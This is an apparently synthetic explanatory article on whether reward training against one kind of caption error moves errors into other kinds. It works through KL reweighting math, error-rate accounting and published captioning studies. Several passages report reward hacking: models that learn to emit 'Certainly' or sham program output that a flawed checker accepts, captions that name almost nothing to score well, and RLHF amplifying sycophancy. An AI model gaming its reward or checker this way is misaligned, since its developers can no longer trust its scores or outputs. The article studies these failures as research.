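# Does training against one kind of error move errors into other kinds?

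## What counts as errors migrating, and what only looks like it?

Developers usually finish training a language model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Often the score covers one kind of mistake that a program can count, such as a caption that mentions an object missing from the picture, code that fails its tests, or a summary sentence that the source document does not support. Mistakes that the score doesn't cover might stay equally common, become rarer along with the penalized kind, or become more common. People call the last case errors migrating.

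In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained InstructBLIP, an image-captioning model, with a reward for not naming absent objects. They based the reward on CHAIR, a standard measure of the share of objects named in a caption that are absent from the picture. After training, the share of named objects that were really in the picture rose from 72.9% to 93.7%, but the share of objects in the pictures that the captions named fell from 71.3% to 20.6%. Captions that named almost nothing received high rewards because they rarely included an absent object. Nguyen and colleagues ran this version to expose the flaw, and their own method also rewards captions for covering more of the objects in the picture.

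Neither reward depends on colours or positions, so a caption that correctly mentions a bus but gets its colour wrong scores the same as one that gets the colour right. Nguyen and colleagues list wrong attributes and wrong relations among the errors their method does not directly optimize, and they report no separate rate for either. Their results therefore don't show how training affected the rate of colour errors.

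### How a reward changes a model

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. Researchers call the model in this role the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a training loop that samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make better-scoring outputs more probable. Developers don't have to show the model a correct caption. The score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality they want.

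Several algorithms do this. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), compares the reward an output earned with the reward a second network predicted, and raises or lowers the output's probability accordingly. It also limits how far a single update can usefully move that probability. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the second network's prediction with the average score of a group of outputs sampled for the same prompt. Each output becomes more or less likely depending on whether it scored above or below that average. Direct preference optimization, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy without a reward model, using pairs of outputs in which people have marked one as better.

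GRPO gives each output a single score, and Lambert points out that every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output gets the same credit. If the highest-scoring of eight captions for a street scene names only real objects but calls a green bus red, the update makes "red" more likely along with everything else in that caption. Over many captions such accidents cancel out, unless wrong colours tend to appear in captions that score well.

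Most such training also includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The training then maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where r(x, y) is the reward for output y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over outputs that the policy itself produces, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). An output that the policy now writes ten times as often as the reference did adds ln 10, about 2.3, to that average each time it appears. One that is as likely as before adds nothing. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains it, the policy may improve its reward but has to pay for raising the probability of responses that the reference considered unlikely. A large β keeps the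 model near its starting point and a small one leaves more room to chase reward. Lambert notes that many developers who train models for reasoning switch the penalty off entirely.

The KL penalty does not depend on whether an answer is true. The penalty for moving probability from "green" to "red" is the same whether the bus is green or red, so it limits change in general and does not specifically prevent new mistakes.

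### Four outcomes

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) sorts caption errors into three types. Object errors mention things that are not in the image. Attribute errors give a visible object the wrong colour, size, number, material or action. Relation errors misdescribe how objects relate to each other, such as saying a cup is on a table when it is on the floor.

The *target category* is the kind of error that the training reward penalizes. An *off-target category* is any other kind, whether or not anyone measures it. The target category includes only what the reward actually counts, which can be narrower than the reward's name suggests. For example, the object labels in COCO, the photograph collection that Nguyen and colleagues used, cover 80 types of object. Fountains are not among them, so a reward that checks only those types leaves an invented fountain off-target, even though it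 is an invented object.

Training that penalizes the target category may also lower an off-target error rate, which is called *spillover*. This could happen if the model came to rely more on the image and less on what such scenes usually contain, since that would help with colours as well as objects. If the off-target rate stays the same, the remaining mistakes are *residual error*, which existed before the training and was not affected by it. If the penalty raises the rate, that is *displacement*.

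*Omission*, which can accompany any of these, means leaving out correct and relevant content. It lowers the number of false statements without adding any knowledge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counted invented claims and missing facts separately in its captioning experiments. Two rewards that gave each caption a single overall score cut invented claims quickly, but the captions got shorter and missing facts rose. A more detailed reward listed individual errors and weighted them by severity. Changing from equal weights to the heaviest weights on severe errors reduced invented claims from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption on average, but increased missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92.

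Shorter captions also complicate the measurement, because the error rate depends on length. Nguyen and colleagues asked InstructBLIP, with no further training, for both short and detailed captions. Of the objects named, 2% to 5% were absent from the picture in the short captions and 26% to 27% in the detailed ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports the same pattern: as captions grow longer, they introduce more invented objects and fewer real ones. Training that merely shortens captions can therefore lower the object error rate without making the model better at recognizing objects.

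### Share, count and rate

A change in errors can easily look like displacement. Take a hypothetical captioning model that is trained not to mention objects missing from the image, and that describes the same test images before and after this training. Before training, its captions contain 5,000 object mentions, 400 of them false, and 2,000 attribute statements, 200 of them false. After training, they contain 4,000 object mentions, 100 of them false.

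The object errors have fallen from 8% of mentions to 2.5%. Fewer mentions account for 80 of the 300 errors that disappeared, since 4,000 mentions at the old rate would have included 320 false ones. The lower error rate accounts for the other 220. Correct mentions have also fallen, from 4,600 to 3,900, and if those 700 objects were worth naming, leaving them out is an error of omission.

What happened to the attributes is still open. Here are four possibilities.

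| False attribute statements | Attribute error rate | Attribute share of all errors | Total errors | What happened to attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 2,000 (before training) | 10% | 33% | 600 | – |
| 200 of 2,000 | 10% | 67% | 300 | Nothing: residual error |
| 300 of 3,000 | 10% | 75% | 400 | More statements, same rate |
| 320 of 2,000 | 16% | 76% | 420 | Displacement, total down |
| 560 of 2,000 | 28% | 85% | 660 | Displacement, total up |

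If 200 of 2,000 attribute statements are false both before and after training, the attribute error rate has not changed. Attribute errors have still doubled as a share of all errors, from a third to two thirds, because the model now makes fewer object errors. A chart of the trained model's errors by type would show attributes as its main weakness, and a reader could easily conclude that training had caused it.

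Counts can mislead in a different way. With 300 false statements out of 3,000, the captions contain 100 more wrong attributes than before, but also 900 more correct ones. The model mentions attributes more often, but its error rate is unchanged at 10%. The count is worth reporting because someone correcting the captions by hand has 100 more errors to fix, but it isn't evidence that the model got worse at attributes.

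With 320 false statements out of 2,000, the rate has risen from 10% to 16%, and that increase needs explaining. But the share is 76%, barely different from the 75% when the rate didn't change, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the shares alone.

The useful figure is the rate per opportunity, which is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of statements in which that kind could occur. Suppose a caption mentions a red bicycle and there is no bicycle. *HalLoc* (2025), a scheme for marking caption errors word by word, counts only "bicycle" as the object error, not the missing object's attributes. An evaluator still has to decide whether "red" is a false attribute statement. If it is, then training that removes invented bicycles also removes false colours, and the attribute rate can fall even if the model describes real objects no better. For example, if 75 of the 200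 false attributes belonged to invented objects that the training removed, the rate would fall from 10% (200 of 2,000) to 6.5% (125 of 1,925), which looks like spillover. The same effect could hide a real rise in false attributes of real objects. Counting attributes only for objects that are in the picture avoids the problem.

Broad categories can also make errors seem to migrate. "Attributes" includes both colours and numbers of things, and models do worse on numbers. Before its reward training, the captioner in *ClaimDiff-RL* scored 71 out of 100 on colours and 44 on numbers. If training led captions to mention fewer colours and more numbers, the overall attribute error rate would rise even if the model had become no worse at either.

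Errors also have to be counted the same way before and after training. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* experiments, an AI judge checked the same model's captions of 160 images twice, once with a human-written caption to compare against and once without. The judge found 1.52 invented claims per caption with the comparison and 0.97 without it, a drop of more than a third from the change of method alone.

### A run without the penalty

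An error rate can rise during training for reasons other than the penalty, such as the mix of prompts or other terms in the reward. If a second run, identical except that it lacks the object penalty, also ends with 320 false attributes out of 2,000, the penalty did not cause the increase. Showing displacement therefore requires a comparison run as well as rates per opportunity.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a good example of the second requirement, although they penalized length rather than an error. They trained a small language model with GRPO, subtracting zero, four or eight points for every 100 tokens of a response, and ran each setting four times. With the penalty, responses became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without it, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level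 of the original model. The runs differed only in the penalty, so they could attribute the shift to it rather than to the rest of the training.

Sometimes the penalty is the entire reward, as in the CHAIR-only captioning run. Without the penalty, only the KL term remains, and that term is best satisfied when the model does not change, so the untrained model can serve as the comparison. A run with a different reward is also a useful comparison. When Nguyen and colleagues rewarded coverage of real objects as well as accuracy, 93.2% of named objects were present, almost the same as with CHAIR alone, but the captions covered 70.2% of the objects in the pictures instead of 20.6%. They ran each version only once, so small differences mean little, but the 50-point gap in coverage is large enough to attribute the near-empty captions to the choice of reward.

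### Two separate questions

Off-target errors can rise even when total errors fall. In the invented example, if 320 of the 2,000 attributes are false, attribute errors have risen but total errors have fallen from 600 to 420. If 560 are false, total errors have risen too, to 660. The total stays at 600 if 500 attributes (25%) are false, because the new attribute errors then equal the 300 object errors that the training removed. A displacement ratio expresses this comparison as one number.

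Lamparth and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify attempts to fix a reward. They ask whether the fix shifted some other unwanted feature of the outputs, and separately whether true quality went up or down. They call a fix a "contaminated success" if it shifts another unwanted feature but still improves quality overall. Training that moves errors into other kinds while reducing their total number produces the same sort of result, and for many purposes a developer would accept it.

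Whether they should accept it depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does. The totals above count every false statement equally, but a wrong number of pills in a photograph of a medicine tray matters more than an invented chair in the background. If each wrong attribute did three times the harm of an invented object, the total weighted by harm would rise from 1,000 to 1,060, even though the number of errors fell from 600 to 420.

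## Why would penalizing one kind of error change the others?

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs for a prompt add up to one. If a penalty makes captions with invented objects less likely, other captions must become more likely, and some of those may contain wrong colours or numbers. If training uses a KL penalty and the model can set every probability freely, a short calculation gives the exact amount of probability each caption gains.

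### The best policy under a penalty

Take a single prompt and give each output y a weight that depends on its reward:

w(y) = exp( r(y) / β ).

Now multiply each output's reference probability by its weight, and rescale so that the total is one again:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · w(y) / E[w],

where E[w] is the average weight under the reference policy. Replacing r with β · log w in the training objective and rearranging gives

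E_π[r] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log E[w] − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof.

Let N be the number of off-target errors in an output. Its average under the new policy is E[N·w] / E[w], with both averages taken under the reference policy. Subtracting the old average, E[N], leaves

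change in N = Cov(N, w) / E[w].

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded property of an output, and *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states the same identity for changes in true reward. The covariance is positive when outputs with large weights tend to have more off-target errors. If the reward only subtracts points for target errors, outputs without target errors have the largest weights. Off-target errors therefore rise when they are concentrated in those outputs, and fall when they tend to occur alongside target errors. Both the covariance and E[w] depend only on the reward and the model before training.

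### At most one error per caption

Suppose a model gives a picture one of four captions, and the one with an invented object has a probability of 0.3. The reward is −1 for that caption and 0 for the others, and β is 0.5. The caption with the invented object then has a weight of e⁻², about 0.135, and the others each have a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.135, or about 0.741.

| Caption | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
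|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 1 | 0.540 |
| Invented object | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.055 |
| Wrong attribute | 0.20 | 1 | 0.270 |
| Vague but true | 0.10 | 1 | 0.135 |

Attribute errors rise from 0.20 to 0.27, although the reward does not favour them. The total error still falls, from 0.5 to about 0.325. The invented object loses 0.245 in probability, of which 0.140 goes to the correct caption, 0.070 to the wrong attribute and 0.035 to the vague caption.

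If no caption has more than one error, total error is the probability that a caption contains an error. The penalty multiplies the probability of every caption without a target error by the same factor, 1/E[w], which is greater than one. Error-free captions therefore become more likely and total error must fall, unless the model never produces an error-free caption for the prompt, in which case total error stays the same. Attribute errors can rise to at most 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, because even an infinitely strong penalty can only remove the invented-object caption altogether.

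Whether this rise counts as displacement depends on the error rate per opportunity, which here means per attribute statement. If the correct, invented-object and wrong-attribute captions each contain one attribute statement, that rate rises from 22% (0.2 of 0.9) to 31% (0.270 of 0.865) after training. But if the invented-object caption contains none, the rate is one in three both before and after training, and attribute errors rise only because the model makes more attribute statements.

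### When the alternative has more errors

Now suppose the model can produce only two captions for a picture, each with probability 0.5. One contains a single invented object and the other contains two wrong attributes. With the same penalty and the same β, the first caption's probability falls to 0.119 and the second's rises to 0.881. Expected errors rise from 1.5 to about 1.88 per caption. Object errors fall from 0.5 to 0.12 while attribute errors rise from 1 to 1.76, so the model adds two attribute errors for each object error it removes.

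If the reward depends only on whether an output contains a target error, off-target errors rise when outputs without the target error contain more of them, on average, than outputs with it, and fall when they contain fewer. The same comparison for errors of all kinds determines whether total errors rise or fall. A developer could estimate these averages by sampling captions from the model before this training. A stronger penalty makes the change larger but cannot reverse it.

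The effect is harder to predict when the reward has more than two values. When the penalty is weak compared with β, the change in off-target errors is roughly Cov(N, r)/β, so its direction depends on whether those errors correlate positively or negatively with the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that under stronger optimization, a few rare outputs with very high rewards can dominate the weights and reverse that direction.

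The comparison also has to hold within each prompt. Suppose a model always describes an easy picture correctly. For a hard picture, it writes two captions equally often, one with an object error and an attribute error, the other with two attribute errors. Across both pictures, captions with an object error contain one attribute error on average, and captions without one contain 0.67. These averages wrongly suggest that penalizing object errors will reduce attribute errors. The penalty can't move probability from the hard picture to the easy one. On the hard picture, it favours the caption with two attribute errors, so the average number of attribute errors per caption there rises from 1.5 to 1.88.

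Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence for the reweighting argument, but it doesn't test training, because choosing among samples doesn't change the model's parameters.

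### What the formula leaves out

A real model can't adjust the probability of each caption separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. An update that makes the model less likely to invent a bicycle in one picture can also change how it describes a bus in another. Spillover is therefore possible, for example when training leads the model to make better use of the image.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model that shows how one output affects another. Each output y has a list of features φ(y), and a score computed from those features determines its probability. During training without a KL penalty, the score changes at the rate

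π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all other outputs z. The advantage A is an output's reward minus the current average reward, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how much two outputs have in common. An output's score can therefore fall because training penalizes other outputs that resemble it.

In the example with four captions, the average reward is −0.3. The invented-object caption has an advantage of −0.7, and each of the others has +0.3. If each caption has a single feature of size one that no other caption shares, the wrong-attribute caption's score initially rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The average score isn't changing at that point, so attribute errors become more likely, as the formula predicts.

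Now suppose the invented-object and wrong-attribute captions share another feature, also of size one, representing guessing instead of using the image. The wrong-attribute caption now raises its own score at a rate of 0.12, but the invented-object caption lowers it at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The score therefore falls at a rate of 0.09, slightly faster than the average score, which falls at 0.075, so attribute errors start to become rarer. The reward and starting probabilities are unchanged, but the early result is spillover instead of displacement.

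With a KL penalty and enough training, even this small model could reach the reweighted policy, because each caption also has a feature of its own. A large network may never reach it, because it has to describe every picture with one set of parameters and developers stop training after a limited number of steps.

Without a KL penalty, every policy that avoids invented objects earns the same reward, and the course of training determines which one the model reaches. If the captions share no features, the scores of the correct, wrong-attribute and vague captions initially rise at rates of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. Whichever of the three was most likely before training extends its lead over the other two. Here that is the correct caption, but in another model it could be the vague one.

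Sharing parameters can also make other errors worse. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers, which label pictures rather than write text. The classifiers had to label cars as city cars, such as sedans, or country cars, such as trucks, in pictures built for the study. The background and the object next to the car each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. After ordinary training, accuracy was 11 to 15 percentage points lower when only one of these cues was misleading, and about 69 points lower when both were.

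Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use labels for one cue to make the classifier rely on it less. With background labels only, a misleading object lowered accuracy by 13.6 to 36.4 points, up from 11.3. With object labels only, a misleading background lowered it by 19.1 to 60.2 points, up from 15.4. Yet in all eight cases, accuracy fell less than before when both cues were misleading. With labels for both cues, the methods reduced the loss from each cue, but accuracy on pictures like those in training fell from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

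*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this pattern with a simplified model in which the cues vote on the label. Suppose the car itself has one vote, and the background and the nearby object have two each. For a city car on a city street next to a cow, the car and the street outvote the cow by three to two. If training removes the background's votes, the cow wins by two to one, and the classifier gets the picture wrong. For a city car in a field next to a cow, the classifier is wrong both before and after, but the votes against the right answer fall from four to two. In this model, accuracy on the worst group of pictures never falls as training removes more of the misleading cues, though accuracy on individual groups can.

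### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied a similar problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

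In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task and an unmeasured one. C is the personal cost of that effort, and its second derivatives (C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂) describe how the cost of more effort on a task grows. Raising the pay for the measured task changes effort on the unmeasured task at the rate

−C₁₂ / ( C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² ).

The denominator is positive, so the sign of the effect depends on C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, and rewarding the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one, as in displacement. Effort on the unmeasured task rises, as in spillover, if C₁₂ is negative and work on one task makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when an unmeasured task is essential and competes directly for the worker's attention, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for measured performance.

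The comparison is limited because a language model doesn't have a limited supply of effort or get tired. If reducing one kind of error increases another, something else must cause the tradeoff, such as a limit on caption length.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes stronger assumptions and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about AI systems. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Because the attributes share limited resources, the AI system can always gain a little of one by giving up some of another. The system maximizes a reward that includes only some of the attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

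Their main theorem is that overall value eventually falls below any chosen level if two further conditions hold. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In their example, a system recommends content to maximize advertising revenue and engagement quality, but ignores diversity and community well-being. Overall value rises at first and then drops.

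These assumptions only partly fit captions. Once a model has stopped inventing objects, its object score can't improve further, so it has nothing more to gain from getting colours wrong. If making better use of the image improves both objects and colours, the two don't compete for a resource as the theorem requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, an increase in a suitably chosen reward is a real improvement. A KL penalty offers much weaker protection because it doesn't hold any particular error rate fixed.

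Adding the missing attributes to the reward may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to systems trained to value every attribute that people value, and finds conditions under which maximizing the systems' goals can still be disastrous.

### Where the errors can go

The simplest way for a model to avoid a penalty is to leave statements out. Suppose a statement has a probability p of being true, and the reward subtracts one point if it is false but adds nothing if it is true. Including the statement loses 1 − p points on average and leaving it out loses none, so the model does better to omit even a statement that is 99% likely to be true. If a true statement instead earns c points, including it raises the expected reward when p is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 80% for c = 0.25. This is why rewarding accuracy alone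 led to nearly empty captions in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, and why also rewarding coverage prevented them.

If something else in the training favours long captions, the model may replace one kind of claim with another to keep its captions long. Instead of mentioning a bicycle that might not be there, it could say how many windows a building has. The number of counting errors would then go up even if the model counts as well as before.

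The model can also still mention an object but use vaguer words, such as "a vehicle" instead of "a motorcycle". The vaguer caption is more likely to be true, so the count of false statements tends to fall even though the reader learns less. Shang and colleagues show how training can get stuck on such mediocre outputs. In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre output started out much more likely than the best one, training moved the probability to it and then stalled. Lowering its reward to −1 led the model directly to the best output, even though that reward wrongly rated the mediocre output as no better than the worst ones.

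Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. One instruction might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only that one, while giving a point only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work well.

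Their analysis also suggests that an incomplete reward does little harm if the model almost never produces the outputs that the reward overrates. A caption reward that ignores colours is therefore riskier for a model that already gets many colours wrong.

Errors can also move to places where the checker, the program or model that computes the reward, consistently misses them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that random mistakes by a checker only weaken the training signal. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones at random, the signal has 70% of its normal strength but still points in the right direction. Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem because a model can learn to produce outputs that the checker always wrongly accepts, which it can't do when the mistakes are random.

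Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding flaws to a perfect checker. They trained two small language models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With the perfect checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random mistakes by the checker slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. The same happened when the checker rejected correct answers written in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

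Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word. Their arithmetic stayed mostly correct, but accuracy stopped improving before it reached the level of normal training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the models had learned to write what looked like a computer program, followed by an arbitrary number as its output.

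To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a phrase were more or less accurate than the model's other responses to the same question. This is close to the comparison that determines the direction of change in the covariance formula. Rewarding a common phrase that appeared in worse answers made accuracy collapse, while rewarding one that appeared in better answers only limited further improvement. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

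A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues first used a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, then changed it to accept near misses on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it led to worse results, especially for the OLMo model.

They also brought back the perfect checker for some training steps. Where accuracy had only stopped improving, using it every tenth step was mostly enough to fix the problem. Where accuracy had collapsed, they had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases, the models still learned to produce whatever the flawed checker rewarded, but they combined it with correct reasoning.

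## What happens to image descriptions when only invented objects are penalized?

A caption can get an object, an attribute or a relation wrong, but studies define these categories differently. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 1,004 annotated images, divides attributes into state (such as colour or shape), number and action, so a wrong count is an attribute error. Its relation category covers only whether two objects touch.

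Object errors are the easiest of these for a program to check, because it only has to compare the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the picture. Several training methods therefore penalize only invented objects.

### What CHAIR counts

CHAIR comes in two versions. For a single caption,

CHAIR_i = (named objects that are absent from the picture) / (all named objects).

CHAIR_s is the share of captions that name at least one absent object.

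Suppose a picture contains a person, a dog and a frisbee, and a caption names a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a car. Two of the four named objects are not in the picture, so CHAIR_i is 50%. A caption that names only the dog has a CHAIR_i of zero. If the reward is 1 − CHAIR_i, the longer caption gets 0.5 and the shorter one gets 1.

To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues used a reward that they call the Object Consistency Score:

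OCS = 2 · Pre · Rec / (Pre + Rec).

Precision (Pre) is 1 − CHAIR_i, and recall (Rec) is the share of the picture's objects that the caption mentions. The dog-only caption has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its score is 0.50. The longer caption's two invented objects lower its precision to 1/2, but its recall is 2/3, so it now scores higher, at 0.57.

Both scores compare sets of object types. "Three dogs" and "two dogs" add the same single entry to the set, so neither score can detect a wrong count. COCO's 80 object types also leave much out. AMBER's annotations cover 337, including natural features, buildings and more than a dozen common fruits, compared with three in earlier tests.

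Nguyen and colleagues also trained and tested their method on Visual Genome, an image collection with denser annotations, using a language model to pick out the objects in each caption. The share of invented objects fell from 22.3% to 15.6%, much less than the drop from about 26% to 6.8% on COCO. The broader vocabulary may be one reason, but the images and training also differed.

### Fewer objects, shorter captions

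Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how many objects the captions name for every 100 objects in the pictures. The estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over captions.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with an invented object | Objects named per 100 in the pictures | Invented objects among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% | 98 | 27 |
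| 1 − CHAIR_i | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 22 | 1 |
| OCS | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% | 75 | 5 |

With the CHAIR reward, the model named about 76 fewer objects per 100, and about 51 of those were real. It named about 23 fewer with OCS, of which only one was real. OCS therefore greatly reduced invented objects while omitting almost no real ones, at least for the object types on COCO's list.

Captions also became shorter with OCS, from an average of 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the model leaving out speculative or invented details. Length fell by 26% and the number of named objects by 23%, so the captions contain about as much text per object as before. If the model had replaced its invented objects with many other claims, the amount of text per object would probably have risen. However, the average length doesn't show whether the remaining claims are true.

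In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the untrained model described a picture as a pair of zebras play-fighting in the grass, and then mentioned lions and hyenas. After training, it described several zebras in a field, some "standing on top of each other" and others running around, with trees in the background. The new caption drops the lions and hyenas, but it changes the number of zebras and adds claims about their positions and actions. Nguyen and colleagues mark only invented objects in these examples, so a reader can't tell from the marking whether the new claims are right.

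The trained model makes similar statements in other captions. It said a table of vegetables held about 10 different kinds of plants, and it placed one giraffe towards the left of a picture and another further to the right. These examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that the model still makes many statements its reward doesn't check.

The paper's closest thing to a test of those statements is SPICE, a score that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human-written captions. It rose only from 10.9% to 11.0%, although object precision rose by 20 points. SPICE combines all three kinds of content, and the human captions mention only some of what is in each picture, so attribute errors could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The experiment therefore can't distinguish displacement from residual error or spillover.

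### How common are the other errors?

Unpenalized errors matter more if they are already common. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, list the errors in long captions of 200 pictures. The model InstructBLIP averaged 1.23 object errors, 1.05 relation errors and 0.14 attribute errors per caption, so a penalty on invented objects would target only about half of its errors. For another model, mPLUG-Owl2, relation errors were slightly more common than object errors, at 1.33 per caption against 1.25.

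Kim and colleagues also used FaithScore, in which a language model breaks a caption into small facts, such as "the dog is brown", and a second model checks each fact against the picture. By this measure, 19% of the descriptive parts of InstructBLIP's sentences contained an object error, 17% a relation error and 10% an attribute error. Relation errors are again almost as common as object errors, but attribute errors are about half as common instead of one ninth.

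The two methods define attribute errors differently, which may explain part of the gap. The FaithScore category includes counts, colours and miscellaneous facts, while GPT-4V was instructed to ignore subtle inaccuracies. A study could therefore miss a rise in attribute errors because its evaluator counts few of them.

AMBER tests attributes and relations by asking yes/no questions, such as whether there are three dogs in the picture. Wang and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, and seven scored higher on questions about whether an object exists than on questions about attributes or relations. Those scores aren't fully comparable, because the right answer to every existence question is "no". Still, the results give developers no reason to treat attribute and relation errors as minor or leave them unmeasured.

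### Removing one penalty at a time

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that penalizing one kind of error in image descriptions moves errors into other kinds. Their training method, ESREAL, looks for errors in a caption by using an image generator to draw four pictures from it. An object detector then searches for each object named in the caption, both in these pictures and in the original photograph.

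If the detector finds a tennis racket in a drawing but not in the photograph, the word for it receives an object penalty of −1. For an object that appears in both, another model measures how similar the two image regions are, and the attribute penalty is

(similarity − 1) / 2.

This penalty is zero for a perfect match and approaches −1 as the regions differ more. The relation penalty uses the same formula, but replaces the similarity with the cosine of the angle between two arrows. One arrow connects a pair of objects in the drawing, and the other connects the same pair in the photograph. If the caption puts a dog to the left of a man when the dog is on the right, the arrows point in opposite directions and the word "left" receives a penalty of −1.

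ESREAL also rewards each caption for how closely the whole drawing resembles the photograph. Kim and colleagues included this reward partly to stop the model from avoiding penalties by leaving things out. When they compared correct captions with deliberately corrupted versions, the checks gave the corrupted caption the larger penalty only 78% of the time.

They then trained InstructBLIP with the full reward and with parts of it removed. GPT-4V counted the following errors per caption.

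| Training reward | Object | Attribute | Relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1.23 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Full ESREAL reward | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.49 |
| Without the object penalty | 1.18 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 2.24 |
| Without the attribute penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| Without the relation penalty | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.28 | 2.21 |
| Whole-image reward only | 1.15 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 2.26 |
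| Penalties without the whole-image reward | 0.68 | 0.04 | 1.40 | 2.12 |

When the reward penalized object and attribute errors but not relation errors, relation errors rose from 1.05 to 1.28 per caption. Total errors still fell, from 2.42 to 2.21.

The run with only the whole-image reward is a better comparison than the untrained model, because it differs from this run only in lacking the object and attribute penalties. Adding those penalties removed 0.30 object errors and 0.03 attribute errors per caption but added 0.27 relation errors. The added errors offset about four fifths of the improvement, so the total fell only from 2.26 to 2.21. Kim and colleagues discuss the table as evidence that each penalty reduces its own kind of error, and don't comment on this tradeoff.

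Over 200 captions, the difference is about 256 relation errors against 202. If errors occurred independently, this gap would be about two and a half times the typical chance variation. But each setting has only one published result, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The figures are also errors per caption, not per statement about relations, so the model may simply have made more such statements.

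Object errors, by contrast, barely changed when they were the unpenalized category. With penalties on attributes and relations only, captions averaged 1.18 object errors, compared with 1.15 for the whole-image reward alone, so these errors were residual. Attribute errors were also nearly the same with penalties on objects and relations only (0.09) as with the whole-image reward alone (0.10). But those averages represent roughly 18 and 20 errors in the whole test, too few to reveal a small change in either direction.

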